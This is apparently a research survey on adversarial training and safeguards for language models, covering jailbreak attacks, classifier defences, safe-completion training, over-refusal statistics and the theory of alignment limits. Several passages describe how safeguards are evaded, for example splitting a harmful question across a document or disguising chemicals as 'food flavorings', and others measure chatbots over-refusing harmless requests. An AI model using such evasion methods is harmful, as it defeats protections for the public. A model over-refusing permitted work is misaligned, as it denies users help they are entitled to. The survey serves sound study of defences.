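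The filter could reject a quarter of harmless sentences without spoiling the stories because the language model proposed another sentence. When a chatbot refuses a question, the user gets no such substitute. The gain in robustness was also limited, since a contractor could still fool the final classifier in under half an hour. Members of the research team, who searched in other ways, found more blatant failures than the contractors did.

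### Training against adversarial suffixes

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced a standard set of harmful requests and attacks, along with a training method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 harmful requests, each with an adversarial suffix. At each of 500 training iterations, it draws eight requests, improves their suffixes with five steps of GCG against the current model, and updates the model's weights. Reusing the suffixes saves a lot of time because finding one from scratch takes about 20 minutes. Even so, training a model with 7 billion weights took 16 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

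In *HarmBench*, GCG succeeded against the adversarially trained model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two versions of Llama 2 Chat, previously the most resistant models. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including those that reword the request. The trained model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, while a comparable model built from the same base scored 6.5. *HarmBench* therefore concluded that adversarial training could greatly improve robustness while preserving general performance.

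Later tests showed a much larger loss of helpfulness. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered harmful requests if they were polite. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse requests phrased as commands.

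*MixAT* (2025), which introduced a later training method, includes a broader comparison. The R2D2 model complied with 33.6% of XSTest requests, while Zephyr-7B, a model from the same base without the defence, complied with 98.8%. Their MMLU scores were almost identical, at 56.1% and 56.2%. For 77.5% of the harmful requests, the R2D2 model gave a harmful answer to at least one of seven kinds of prompt, one of which was the plain request.

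Xhonneux and colleagues attribute the misleading results to the test format. A chatbot normally receives each message inside a chat template, a set of markers that show who is speaking. Researchers used the template when they tested safety but left it out for MMLU and similar tests, so a model can refuse almost everything as a chatbot and still score well on MMLU. The equivalent mistake with an image classifier would be to measure robust accuracy with one set of weights and standard accuracy with another. Xhonneux and colleagues recommend paying attention to the template whenever researchers measure robustness and usefulness on the same model.

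### Attacks on embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues also made adversarial training far cheaper. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Embeddings can change by tiny amounts, so the gradient attacks used on images work on them directly. This also brings back a limit ε, although most altered embeddings don't correspond to any real text. The main version of the method works as follows:

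1. The program converts a harmful request into embeddings.
2. In ten gradient steps, it shifts each embedding by at most ε to make the harmful answer more likely. Here ε is 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding.
3. It adjusts the weights to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely, despite the shift.
4. It also trains the model on ordinary conversations.

A second version drops the last step. It compares the probability of each answer with its probability under the original model and trains towards a fixed margin between the refusal and the harmful answer. This keeps the model close to its original behaviour without a separate set of conversations.

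Computing an attack on embeddings takes 20 passes through the network, while R2D2 needs 2,570 per attack and about 299 times as many over a whole training run. PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewords the request, succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr-7B trained with embedding attacks and 40% of the time against Zephyr-7B trained with R2D2. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained a model on the same data without attacking it, robustness did not improve.

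MMLU scores fell only slightly, while MT-Bench scores fell by about one point out of ten. Xhonneux and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-weight model seven times, varying ε and the setting that keeps the model close to the original. A larger ε made the model more robust but lowered its MMLU score, and at the most robust settings the model was useless. These results resemble the curve that Zhang and colleagues traced for images by varying β, but ε measures a distance between embeddings and doesn't correspond to any limit on what an attacker can write.

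The robustness was partly an artefact of the tests, as with many image defences. *MixAT* retested the released Zephyr model and found that PAIR succeeded on 42.5% of requests and at least one attack succeeded on 70%. The model was more helpful than the R2D2 model, but it complied with only 50.8% of XSTest requests.

### Attacks on hidden layers

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, extended the attack to four hidden layers, changing their activity within a limit to steer the model towards a harmful answer. They expected training against these attacks to remove harmful behaviour more thoroughly, because hidden layers represent text more abstractly than embeddings do. On Llama 2, the method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 and matched or beat it on all but one measure.

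For Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, they compared the original model with two versions. One had only refusal training, which uses the same kind of loss without attacks, and the other added attacks on embeddings and hidden layers. The averages over three runs included:

| | Original | Refusal training | With attacks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
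| Success of PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success when the attacker starts the model's answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Success of GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

Refusal training alone gave much of the protection against the last two attacks and did not reduce capability. Adding attacks to the training improved robustness further, most clearly against PAIR, but lowered the MMLU score by about 2.6 points. The attack success rates may be too high because another language model judged the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues checked by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks it counted as successful may have failed.

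The near-perfect compliance depends on which harmless requests are used. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write requests in the style of the harmful ones. On XSTest, another test of over-refusal, *MixAT* measured 63.6% compliance for a released Llama 3 model trained with their method and 98.0% for the original. The same kind of training seems to lower compliance by 0.2 points on the GPT-4 requests and by 34 points on XSTest.

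### Combining attacks and generating more of them

*MixAT* combines two kinds of attack. For about half of the training batches, it takes harmful requests that another language model has reworded to be more persuasive and shifts their embeddings. For the other batches, it shifts the embeddings of the original requests.

Training on reworded requests alone kept Zephyr-7B's XSTest compliance at 94.0%, but at least one attack still succeeded on 77.5% of harmful requests. The combination reduced that share to 15.0% but lowered compliance to 74.0%. The attacks also have to be updated as the model changes during training. Generating them all in advance against the original model doubled the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded.

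Developers can also adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training. *MixAT* uses LoRA to store its changes separately from the original weights, so developers can scale them up or down. At 50% to 100% of full strength, Zephyr kept good robustness and lost little usefulness. Above 100%, it began to refuse many more harmless requests.

Hu and colleagues argue that these methods still train on too few kinds of prompt. A model that resists an optimised attack may still comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. Their method, distributional adversarial training, uses a diffusion language model, which can work backwards from an answer to prompts that might produce it. For each harmful answer, they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 that worked best against the model they were training, and added embedding attacks to those.

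They tested five attacks on 100 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded:

| Model | Training | Requests broken | XSTest compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | None added | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| | Embedding attacks | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| | *MixAT* with GCG | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| | Distributional | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | None added | 100% | 74.8% | 78.9% |
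| | Embedding attacks | 93% | 54.4% | 78.7% |
| | *MixAT* with GCG | 75% | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| | Distributional | 18% | 46.4% | 77.3% |

The older methods look much weaker here than in the experiments that introduced them. Distributional training is far more robust than they are and reduces compliance by a similar amount, 20 points on Llama and 28 on Qwen. MMLU scores barely changed, though Qwen lost 4.6 points on an easier science test. The XSTest figures are not comparable with those in *MixAT*, where the original Llama 3 complied with 98.0% of requests, but both papers show a large drop in compliance.

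Most of distributional training's advantage comes from one attack, which uses the same diffusion technique that produced the training prompts. On Llama, this attack succeeded 32% of the time against distributional training and 88% against embedding training. The other four attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time against distributional training and 13% against embedding training. The comparison is therefore biased towards distributional training, although the harmful requests in the test came from a different collection from those used in training.

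Hu and colleagues also raised the number of generated prompts per harmful answer from 1 to 16. The success rate of the diffusion attack on Llama fell from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed at about 40%. In image classifiers, by contrast, better generated images had raised both robust and standard accuracy. The prompts added here were all aimed at harmful answers, so they gave the model no new examples of harmless requests that look suspicious. One rival method kept its full compliance on XSTest, but it had been trained on XSTest itself, so the result is weak evidence of how it behaves on other harmless requests.

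### Which harmless requests the models refuse

*CHASE* (2026) breaks down over-refusal after adversarial training by type of request. The defending model was trained on prompts from an attacker that learned by trial and error to rewrite harmful requests. In XSTest, the defender answered more than 60% of harmless factual requests but refused more than 70% of harmless requests that involved figurative language, games or stories, or the privacy of fictional characters. It answered only 6 of the 25 figurative requests.

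Jailbreaks often use fictional settings and role play, and *CHASE* presents the refusals as a downside of the model's strength. A story setting somewhat resembles the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues. On ordinary requests, it is a useful sign that violent language is harmless, but an attacker can add a story to any request. A model that stops relying on that sign becomes harder to fool but less helpful to novelists. Unlike the classifier in the theorem, though, a language model can use the rest of the request to infer what the person wants.

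*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains a model to consider unsafe interpretations of a request in its reasoning without letting them decide the answer. This model was more robust to attacks that target the reasoning directly. The paper argues that the trade-off depends on how a model resolves ambiguity as well as on how often it refuses.

Refusing more often does not guarantee robustness. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 finished models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. One model refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. But the models differ in many ways, so the result does not show what happens when one model receives more adversarial training.

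Standard safety training has similar problems. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) applied three training methods to three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. They wanted refusals that didn't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general capability, and behaviour that small edits could correct. No method achieved all three goals.

### Model size and the cost of attacking

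A larger model may be more robust even without adversarial training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested this on two model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They turned the models into classifiers for up to six tasks, such as detecting spam, judging film reviews and checking whether two passwords match. The attacker could add a short string of tokens. Because each task has a correct label, they could count successful attacks much as researchers do for images.

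Increasing model size alone did not consistently improve robustness. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

They then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round, the program attacked the current model, added 200 new adversarial examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unmodified data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer adversarial examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation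 in total because each round required much more.

Accuracy on unmodified text usually stayed the same or rose during this training, unlike in most image experiments. One likely reason is that the attacker could only add a short string to the text. The original text still contained the information needed for the right answer, so a classifier could become robust by ignoring the added string.

Classifiers trained against GCG also resisted some new attacks, including a weaker one that adds a string at the end of the text. When the attacker inserted the string 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. No model reliably resisted a string at the beginning.

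Howe and colleagues also asked who gains when both sides spend more. Let D be the computation spent on adversarial training and A the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. For a model of fixed size, the results roughly follow

$$A \propto D^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1$$

If s were ½, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. The attacker had this advantage at every model size in the study. Larger models shifted the curve in the defender's favour, so Howe and colleagues suggest that attacks could eventually require more compute than defence if the trend continues. They are extrapolating from spam classifiers, and the attacker did even better with attacks that the training had not covered.

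The evidence on chatbots is also mixed. *HarmBench* found no relation between size and robustness within six families of models with 7 to 70 billion weights. But Howe and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 chatbots resisted GCG better, which they attribute to safety training, since larger models learn more from each example. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) suggests that the effect of size depends on the kind of attack. Increasing Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 7 billion weights gave strong protection against GCG, which needs a lot of computation, but left the model nearly as vulnerable to attacks that need little.

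### Reasoning for longer

Developers can also use more computation when a model answers instead of when it is trained. They can let reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply, continue for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied and gave the models no information about the attacks.

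Most of the tasks had clear rules. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page containing hostile instructions. For a fixed attack, more reasoning usually reduced the success rate, often to nearly zero. In some cases the rate rose before it fell, perhaps because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's more complicated demands.

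Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, and the three middle levels differed little from one another. When Zaremba and colleagues reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

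Longer reasoning need not trade robustness for capability, since it generally helps on ordinary tasks too. In a test with images altered by up to 16/255 to fool another model, more reasoning improved accuracy on both the altered images and the originals. However, it makes every answer slower and more expensive, whereas a developer pays for adversarial training once.

More reasoning helped much less with realistic harmful requests. An attacking model could remove the obvious bad intent and ask for general information on the same subject, and it succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to disagreement between the grader and the model's rules about what counts as harmful, not to a failure of robustness. But models also over-refuse ambiguous requests, and the study did not measure over-refusal. The results on clear rules therefore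 provide little evidence about whether reasoning can reduce harmful answers without increasing refusals.

Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and left it more vulnerable to attack. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models benefit from longer reasoning, but found that the effect reverses if the intermediate steps are exposed to an attacker. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when training has already made a model robust, so it may work better alongside adversarial training than in place of it.

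### Whether the cost shrinks with scale

The best available comparison comes from *MixAT*, which applied one training method to four chatbots. Each entry gives the score before and after training:

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 100) | XSTest compliance | Requests broken by any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion | 56.2% → 55.8% | 61.4 → 54.3 | 98.8% → 74.0% | 100% → 15.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 60.8% → 59.1% | 73.3 → 55.6 | 98.0% → 40.0% | 90.0% → 25.0% |
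| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 77.7% → 75.6% | 85.3 → 62.3 | 99.2% → 40.4% | 100% → 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 81.1% → 80.7% | 85.4 → 70.3 | 98.8% → 47.2% | 100% → 7.5% |

MMLU scores fall by at most about two points, with no trend by model size. Compliance falls much more, and it falls least for the smallest model. This may be because Zephyr started with much weaker safety training than Llama.

Only the two Qwen models belong to the same family. After training, the larger one was more robust and its compliance rate on harmless requests was seven percentage points higher, which would be a better trade-off. But when *MixAT* trained the same two models with embedding attacks alone, the larger one was again more robust, and its compliance rate was ten points lower. The robustness figures are based on 40 harmful requests, so 15.0% and 7.5% correspond to six and three requests. These results do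 not establish that over-refusal decreases as models get larger.

None of these experiments adversarially trained a model with more than 32 billion weights. Howe and colleagues covered a wide range of sizes, but their classifiers could not over-refuse. No experiment trained several sizes of one chatbot to equal robustness and compared how many harmless requests each refused. None tested whether adding suspicious-looking harmless requests to the training data would recover the lost compliance on new ones. Testing would be a bigger expense than training in such experiments, at least up to 32 billion weights. *MixAT* estimates that its largest training run cost $52.70 and finds that training costs rise roughly in proportion to model size. It used so few harmful requests because testing takes so much computation.

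## What safeguards cost in deployed language models

The adversarially trained chatbots described above were research models, tested on a few hundred prompts. Companies that run chatbots can count refusals in real conversations and can protect a model without retraining it.

### Screening a model from outside

A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens conversations and can block them. It leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged, whereas adversarial training changes the weights behind every answer. If the classifier allows a conversation, the user gets the answer the chatbot would have given without it, so the classifier can lower a benchmark score only by blocking some of the questions. Its other drawbacks are that it blocks some harmless requests, uses extra compute, and may make the user wait while it checks an answer.

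Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built such a system at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Training has four steps:

1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers of every kind on the list.
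3. Programs translate and reword these texts or wrap them in known jailbreaks, and a language model invents new attacks.
4. The developers fine-tune one language model to screen inputs and another to screen outputs, adding a large pool of harmless text to limit false alarms.

The classifiers are still trained on attacks, but any resulting loss of accuracy affects them and not the chatbot's abilities. After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. This lets the user read the answer as it appears instead of waiting for a final check.

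The threshold plays a similar role to the weight β in TRADES. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Developers can change the threshold without retraining.

### From 44% of traffic to less than 2%

The prototype was set to be very strict. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it, offering rewards of up to $15,000, and about 183 actively took part. Their goal was a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

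For the next version, the developers described many more kinds of harmless content, varied the training data more and reset the thresholds. Anthropic reports that the classifiers, when given rules about chemical weapons only, reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations (about 19 conversations), and compute rose by 23.7%.

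The improved classifiers wrongly blocked about 1.74% of traffic when their rules were as broad as the prototype's, which also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. They also let fewer attacks through on a sample of the prompts people had used against the prototype. This comparison somewhat favours the newer version, because nobody had designed those prompts to defeat it. Still, the drop from 44% to 1.74% is far too large to be explained by simply trading robustness for convenience.

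Sharma and colleagues also held the false-alarm rate fixed and measured how many attacks the classifiers caught. Larger classifiers, more training data and more varied rewording generally caught more. As with images, much of the trade-off therefore depended on scale and method.

### A cheap first check

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways around this design. An attacker can scatter a harmful question across a harmless document and ask the chatbot to reassemble it, or have the chatbot disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". These tricks can also make the chatbot less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

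An "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request, is harder to evade but took 50% more compute than the earlier pair. The developers offset the increase by adding a first stage that needs little compute. In its final version, this stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal activations. In an example with Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then combined the two scores. A false alarm from the probe only triggers this second check, so the probe can be quite sensitive without causing many refusals.

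Training the probe required care, because each training conversation has one label but the probe has to judge it at every token. Suppose that two conversations begin in the same harmless way and only one becomes harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at token t by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

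where z̄ₜ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens, with higher scores meaning more harmful, and τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. Tokens that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight and is heavily penalised.

The main versions compare as follows. A "serious break" is an attack that answered more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

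| System | Compute (earlier pair = 100) | Serious breaks per attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the safeguards now need less compute. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the compute used to run Claude Opus 4.

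The gain in robustness is less certain because serious breaks are rare. At the earlier pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaks on average, and there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. People in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for either two-stage system, but experts outside it found some for the version without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

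Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.050% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the 2025 system used different rules and thresholds and ran on different traffic. Compared with the earlier pair in the table, the drop is only about a third, and two of the intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final one. The 0.050% comes from one month of a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it counts every request the classifiers flagged, including any that were actually harmful.

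An average over all traffic can also hide a much higher refusal rate for some users. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. If 1% of conversations concerned chemistry or biology and all refusals occurred in those conversations, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean the system blocked 5% of them.

### Training for the most helpful safe answer

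OpenAI changed what ChatGPT itself learns to do. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that training a model either to comply or to refuse makes its response depend too much on how a request is worded. In their example, the reasoning model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance but refused a differently worded request for the same information.

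In safe-completion training, one grader scores how well an answer follows the safety rules, s, and another scores how helpful it is, h. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Suppose a detailed answer has h = 1 but breaks the rules badly, so s = 0 and its reward is 0. A bare refusal might have s = 1 and h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation without the dangerous details might have s = 1 and h = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the rules allow. If it can't help directly, it can still raise h by explaining why and suggesting a safe alternative.

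Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with this reward and one to refuse. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but differed from o3 in many other ways. Reviewers who did not see OpenAI's rules judged answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit topics, and some of their comparisons were ties:

| | Matched pair: refusal | Matched pair: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
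|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The matched pair differed only in safety training, so the gain in helpfulness came from the new method and required no loss of safety. Some of the helpfulness lost under the older training was therefore avoidable. Safety did fall slightly on one measure, with an automatic grader rating the safe-completion model as breaking the rules a little more often on openly malicious requests about illicit activity. But unsafe answers from safe-completion models tended to be less harmful. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

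The gain matters less to people with harmless requests than the table suggests. When the matched pair was graded automatically, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests, but only slightly for harmless and ambiguous ones. The scale gives one point to a bare refusal and two to a refusal with safety advice, so a model can raise its score by adding advice to its refusals. The graders also scored helpfulness only for safe answers, and the two models did not give safe answers to the same set of requests. Since both models had safety training, the experiment compares two methods but does not measure how much either reduces helpfulness compared with no safety training.

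### How over-refusal tests are built

XSTest contains 250 handwritten harmless requests, 25 of each of ten types, such as words with two meanings, figurative language and questions about historical events. It also includes 200 similar requests that are harmful, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by answering everything.

OR-Bench, which Cui, Chiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, generates its test requests automatically. In the procedure described in My Weird Prompts' *When Your AI Says No to Everything*, a language model produces harmful requests and rewrites each one as five harmless requests that still sound suspicious. Three other models then check the results and remove any they judge unsafe. Their combined judgement was 93% accurate, against 94% for human experts, so some of the roughly 80,000 requests may be mislabelled, and a model may be right to refuse a few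 of them.

On OR-Bench, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no such relation. Both results compare different finished models, so neither shows what happens when one model is made stricter.

The refusal rate depends heavily on the difficulty of the requests. Claude 2.1, an older model, refused 73% of the requests in OR-Bench. Newer models refused less than 2% of the requests in Anthropic's own test, which uses harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Models have improved, but nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the choice of requests without running both tests on the same model.

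### Over-refusal in the system cards of 2026

A system card is a report that a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, gives results for harmless and harmful requests in 16 subject areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested each model alone and with the system prompt that Claude.ai adds to every conversation, which includes safety instructions:

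| Model | Harmless requests refused, alone | With system prompt | Harmful requests handled safely, alone | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.00% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |

Adding the system prompt made all four models safer without changing their weights, but it also made them more likely to refuse harmless requests. The trade-off was favourable for each model. Fable 5.1's rate of safe responses to harmful requests rose by 4.9 percentage points, while its rate of refusing harmless requests rose by 0.34 points.

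With the system prompt that Claude.ai uses, over-refusal fell by about 40% from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, while the handling of harmful requests hardly changed. The improvement appeared only with this prompt. Without it, over-refusal was already close to zero, and Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests less safely than Fable 5.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responds more safely to unsafe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. The test used difficult requests taken from real use and from people trying to bypass the model's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic each choose their own requests and graders, so their results show how each company's models have changed but can't be used to compare refusal rates between the two companies.

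Progress has also been uneven across subjects. Anthropic found that on security-related programming tasks, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

The percentages in the table leave out the classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside its models. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, most of Anthropic's products pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic acknowledges that the cybersecurity classifiers still block some harmless work, though less than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that reduced switches to a weaker model on biology questions by about 85%.

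Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to approved users. Comparing the two isolates the effect of the classifiers. On offensive cybersecurity tests, the classifiers flag requests so consistently that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5.1 performs better than any model Anthropic had released before. This loss of measured ability is large and deliberate. But both models went through the same safety training, so measuring the effect of that training on ability would require a version without it. Anthropic has some outside evaluators test such versions but does not release them publicly.

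## Which lessons carry over to safety training

Robust image classifiers lose accuracy, but that is evidence about language models only if safety training reduces capability for similar reasons.

### Who draws the comparison

FAR AI draws the most direct parallel with alignment in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, which describes a "robustness tax" analogous to the alignment tax and cites the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. It also compares the accuracy of published models. DensePure, a leading certified defence of 2022, had 84% standard accuracy on ImageNet, which ordinary models had reached four years earlier. DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean attacked images, lowered accuracy on a dataset of celebrity faces from 99.43% to 94%. FAR AI infers that the most capable AI systems at any time may be especially vulnerable. A developer who wants a robust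 system might have to build one that is more capable than necessary and then give up some of that capability.

These figures show that robust models lagged behind ordinary ones in 2022, but they don't show that this is inevitable. The ImageNet comparison is between a specialised defence and ordinary models with different designs, and a footnote in the essay cites training methods that had already reduced the tax. FAR AI's main concern, that helper models must be robust, doesn't depend on the analogy. The analogy matters only for the further conclusion that safety training must make a model less capable.

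Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) draw a different lesson from the same research. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, they warn that work on language models may repeat the testing mistakes that made many defences for image models look better than they were.

### Identical requests from different people

An alignment cost would be inherent if the right response depended on information missing from the model's input. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot receives 1,000 identically worded questions about how a pesticide affects the nervous system, 980 from people with harmless reasons and 20 from people who want to poison someone.

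A model that sees only the text cannot tell the two groups apart. If it answers everyone, it helps 20 poisoners, and if it refuses everyone, it fails 980 harmless users. If it refuses requests at random, it turns away an average of 49 harmless users for every poisoner. More training data or a larger model would not improve this ratio, because nothing in the text indicates who is asking.

Attackers can create this kind of ambiguity. Suppose 15 of the 20 at first mention what they plan to do. The model can refuse those 15 without failing anyone else. Once they learn to leave out the plan, their requests look like all the others. Similarly, in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack makes inputs of one class look like inputs of the other.

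The developer can change the result by giving the model more information. Suppose the system can check whether a user works at a registered laboratory, and that 700 of the harmless users and one of the harmful ones do. The chatbot can also give a partial answer, such as the symptoms of poisoning without the doses. Suppose this gives harmless users 70% of the help they wanted and poisoners 10%. Counted in full answers, the options compare as follows:

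| Policy | Help lost by harmless users | Help given to harmful users |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 0 | 20 |
| Refuse everyone | 980 | 0 |
| Answer one request in ten, at random | 882 | 2 |
| Answer registered users only | 280 | 1 |
| Give everyone a partial answer | 294 | 2 |
| Full answer if registered, partial answer otherwise | 84 | 2.9 |

For the same amount of harm, harmless users lose a third as much from partial answers as from random refusals. OpenAI's safe-completion training relies on partial answers, and Anthropic's restrictions on access to Claude Mythos 5.1 rely on knowing who the user is. Neither remedy is perfect. Poisoners can copy a claim such as "I am a toxicologist" into their prompts, and some may steal the credentials that a stricter check requires.

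No policy in the table brings both numbers to zero, so some loss is unavoidable given what the system knows. That loss is entirely withheld help, and nothing in the example would make the model worse at mathematics or programming.

### A prompt for every remaining behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that safety training leaves a model open to attack if it only makes bad behaviour rare. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

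$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before anyone enters a prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1. The theorem assumes that the ill-behaved part has an average score of at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the two parts remain distinguishable, meaning that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next sentences averages more than β when the text so far comes from the ill-behaved part. Then for any ε above zero, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

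$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

The attacker writes the prompt in the style of the ill-behaved part. Each sentence then multiplies the odds that the text comes from that part by roughly e^β. For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. If β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.4 sentences when ln(1/α) is 20 and 3.4 when it is 30. So safety training that made the ill-behaved part about 22,000 times rarer would make the attacker write only one more sentence.

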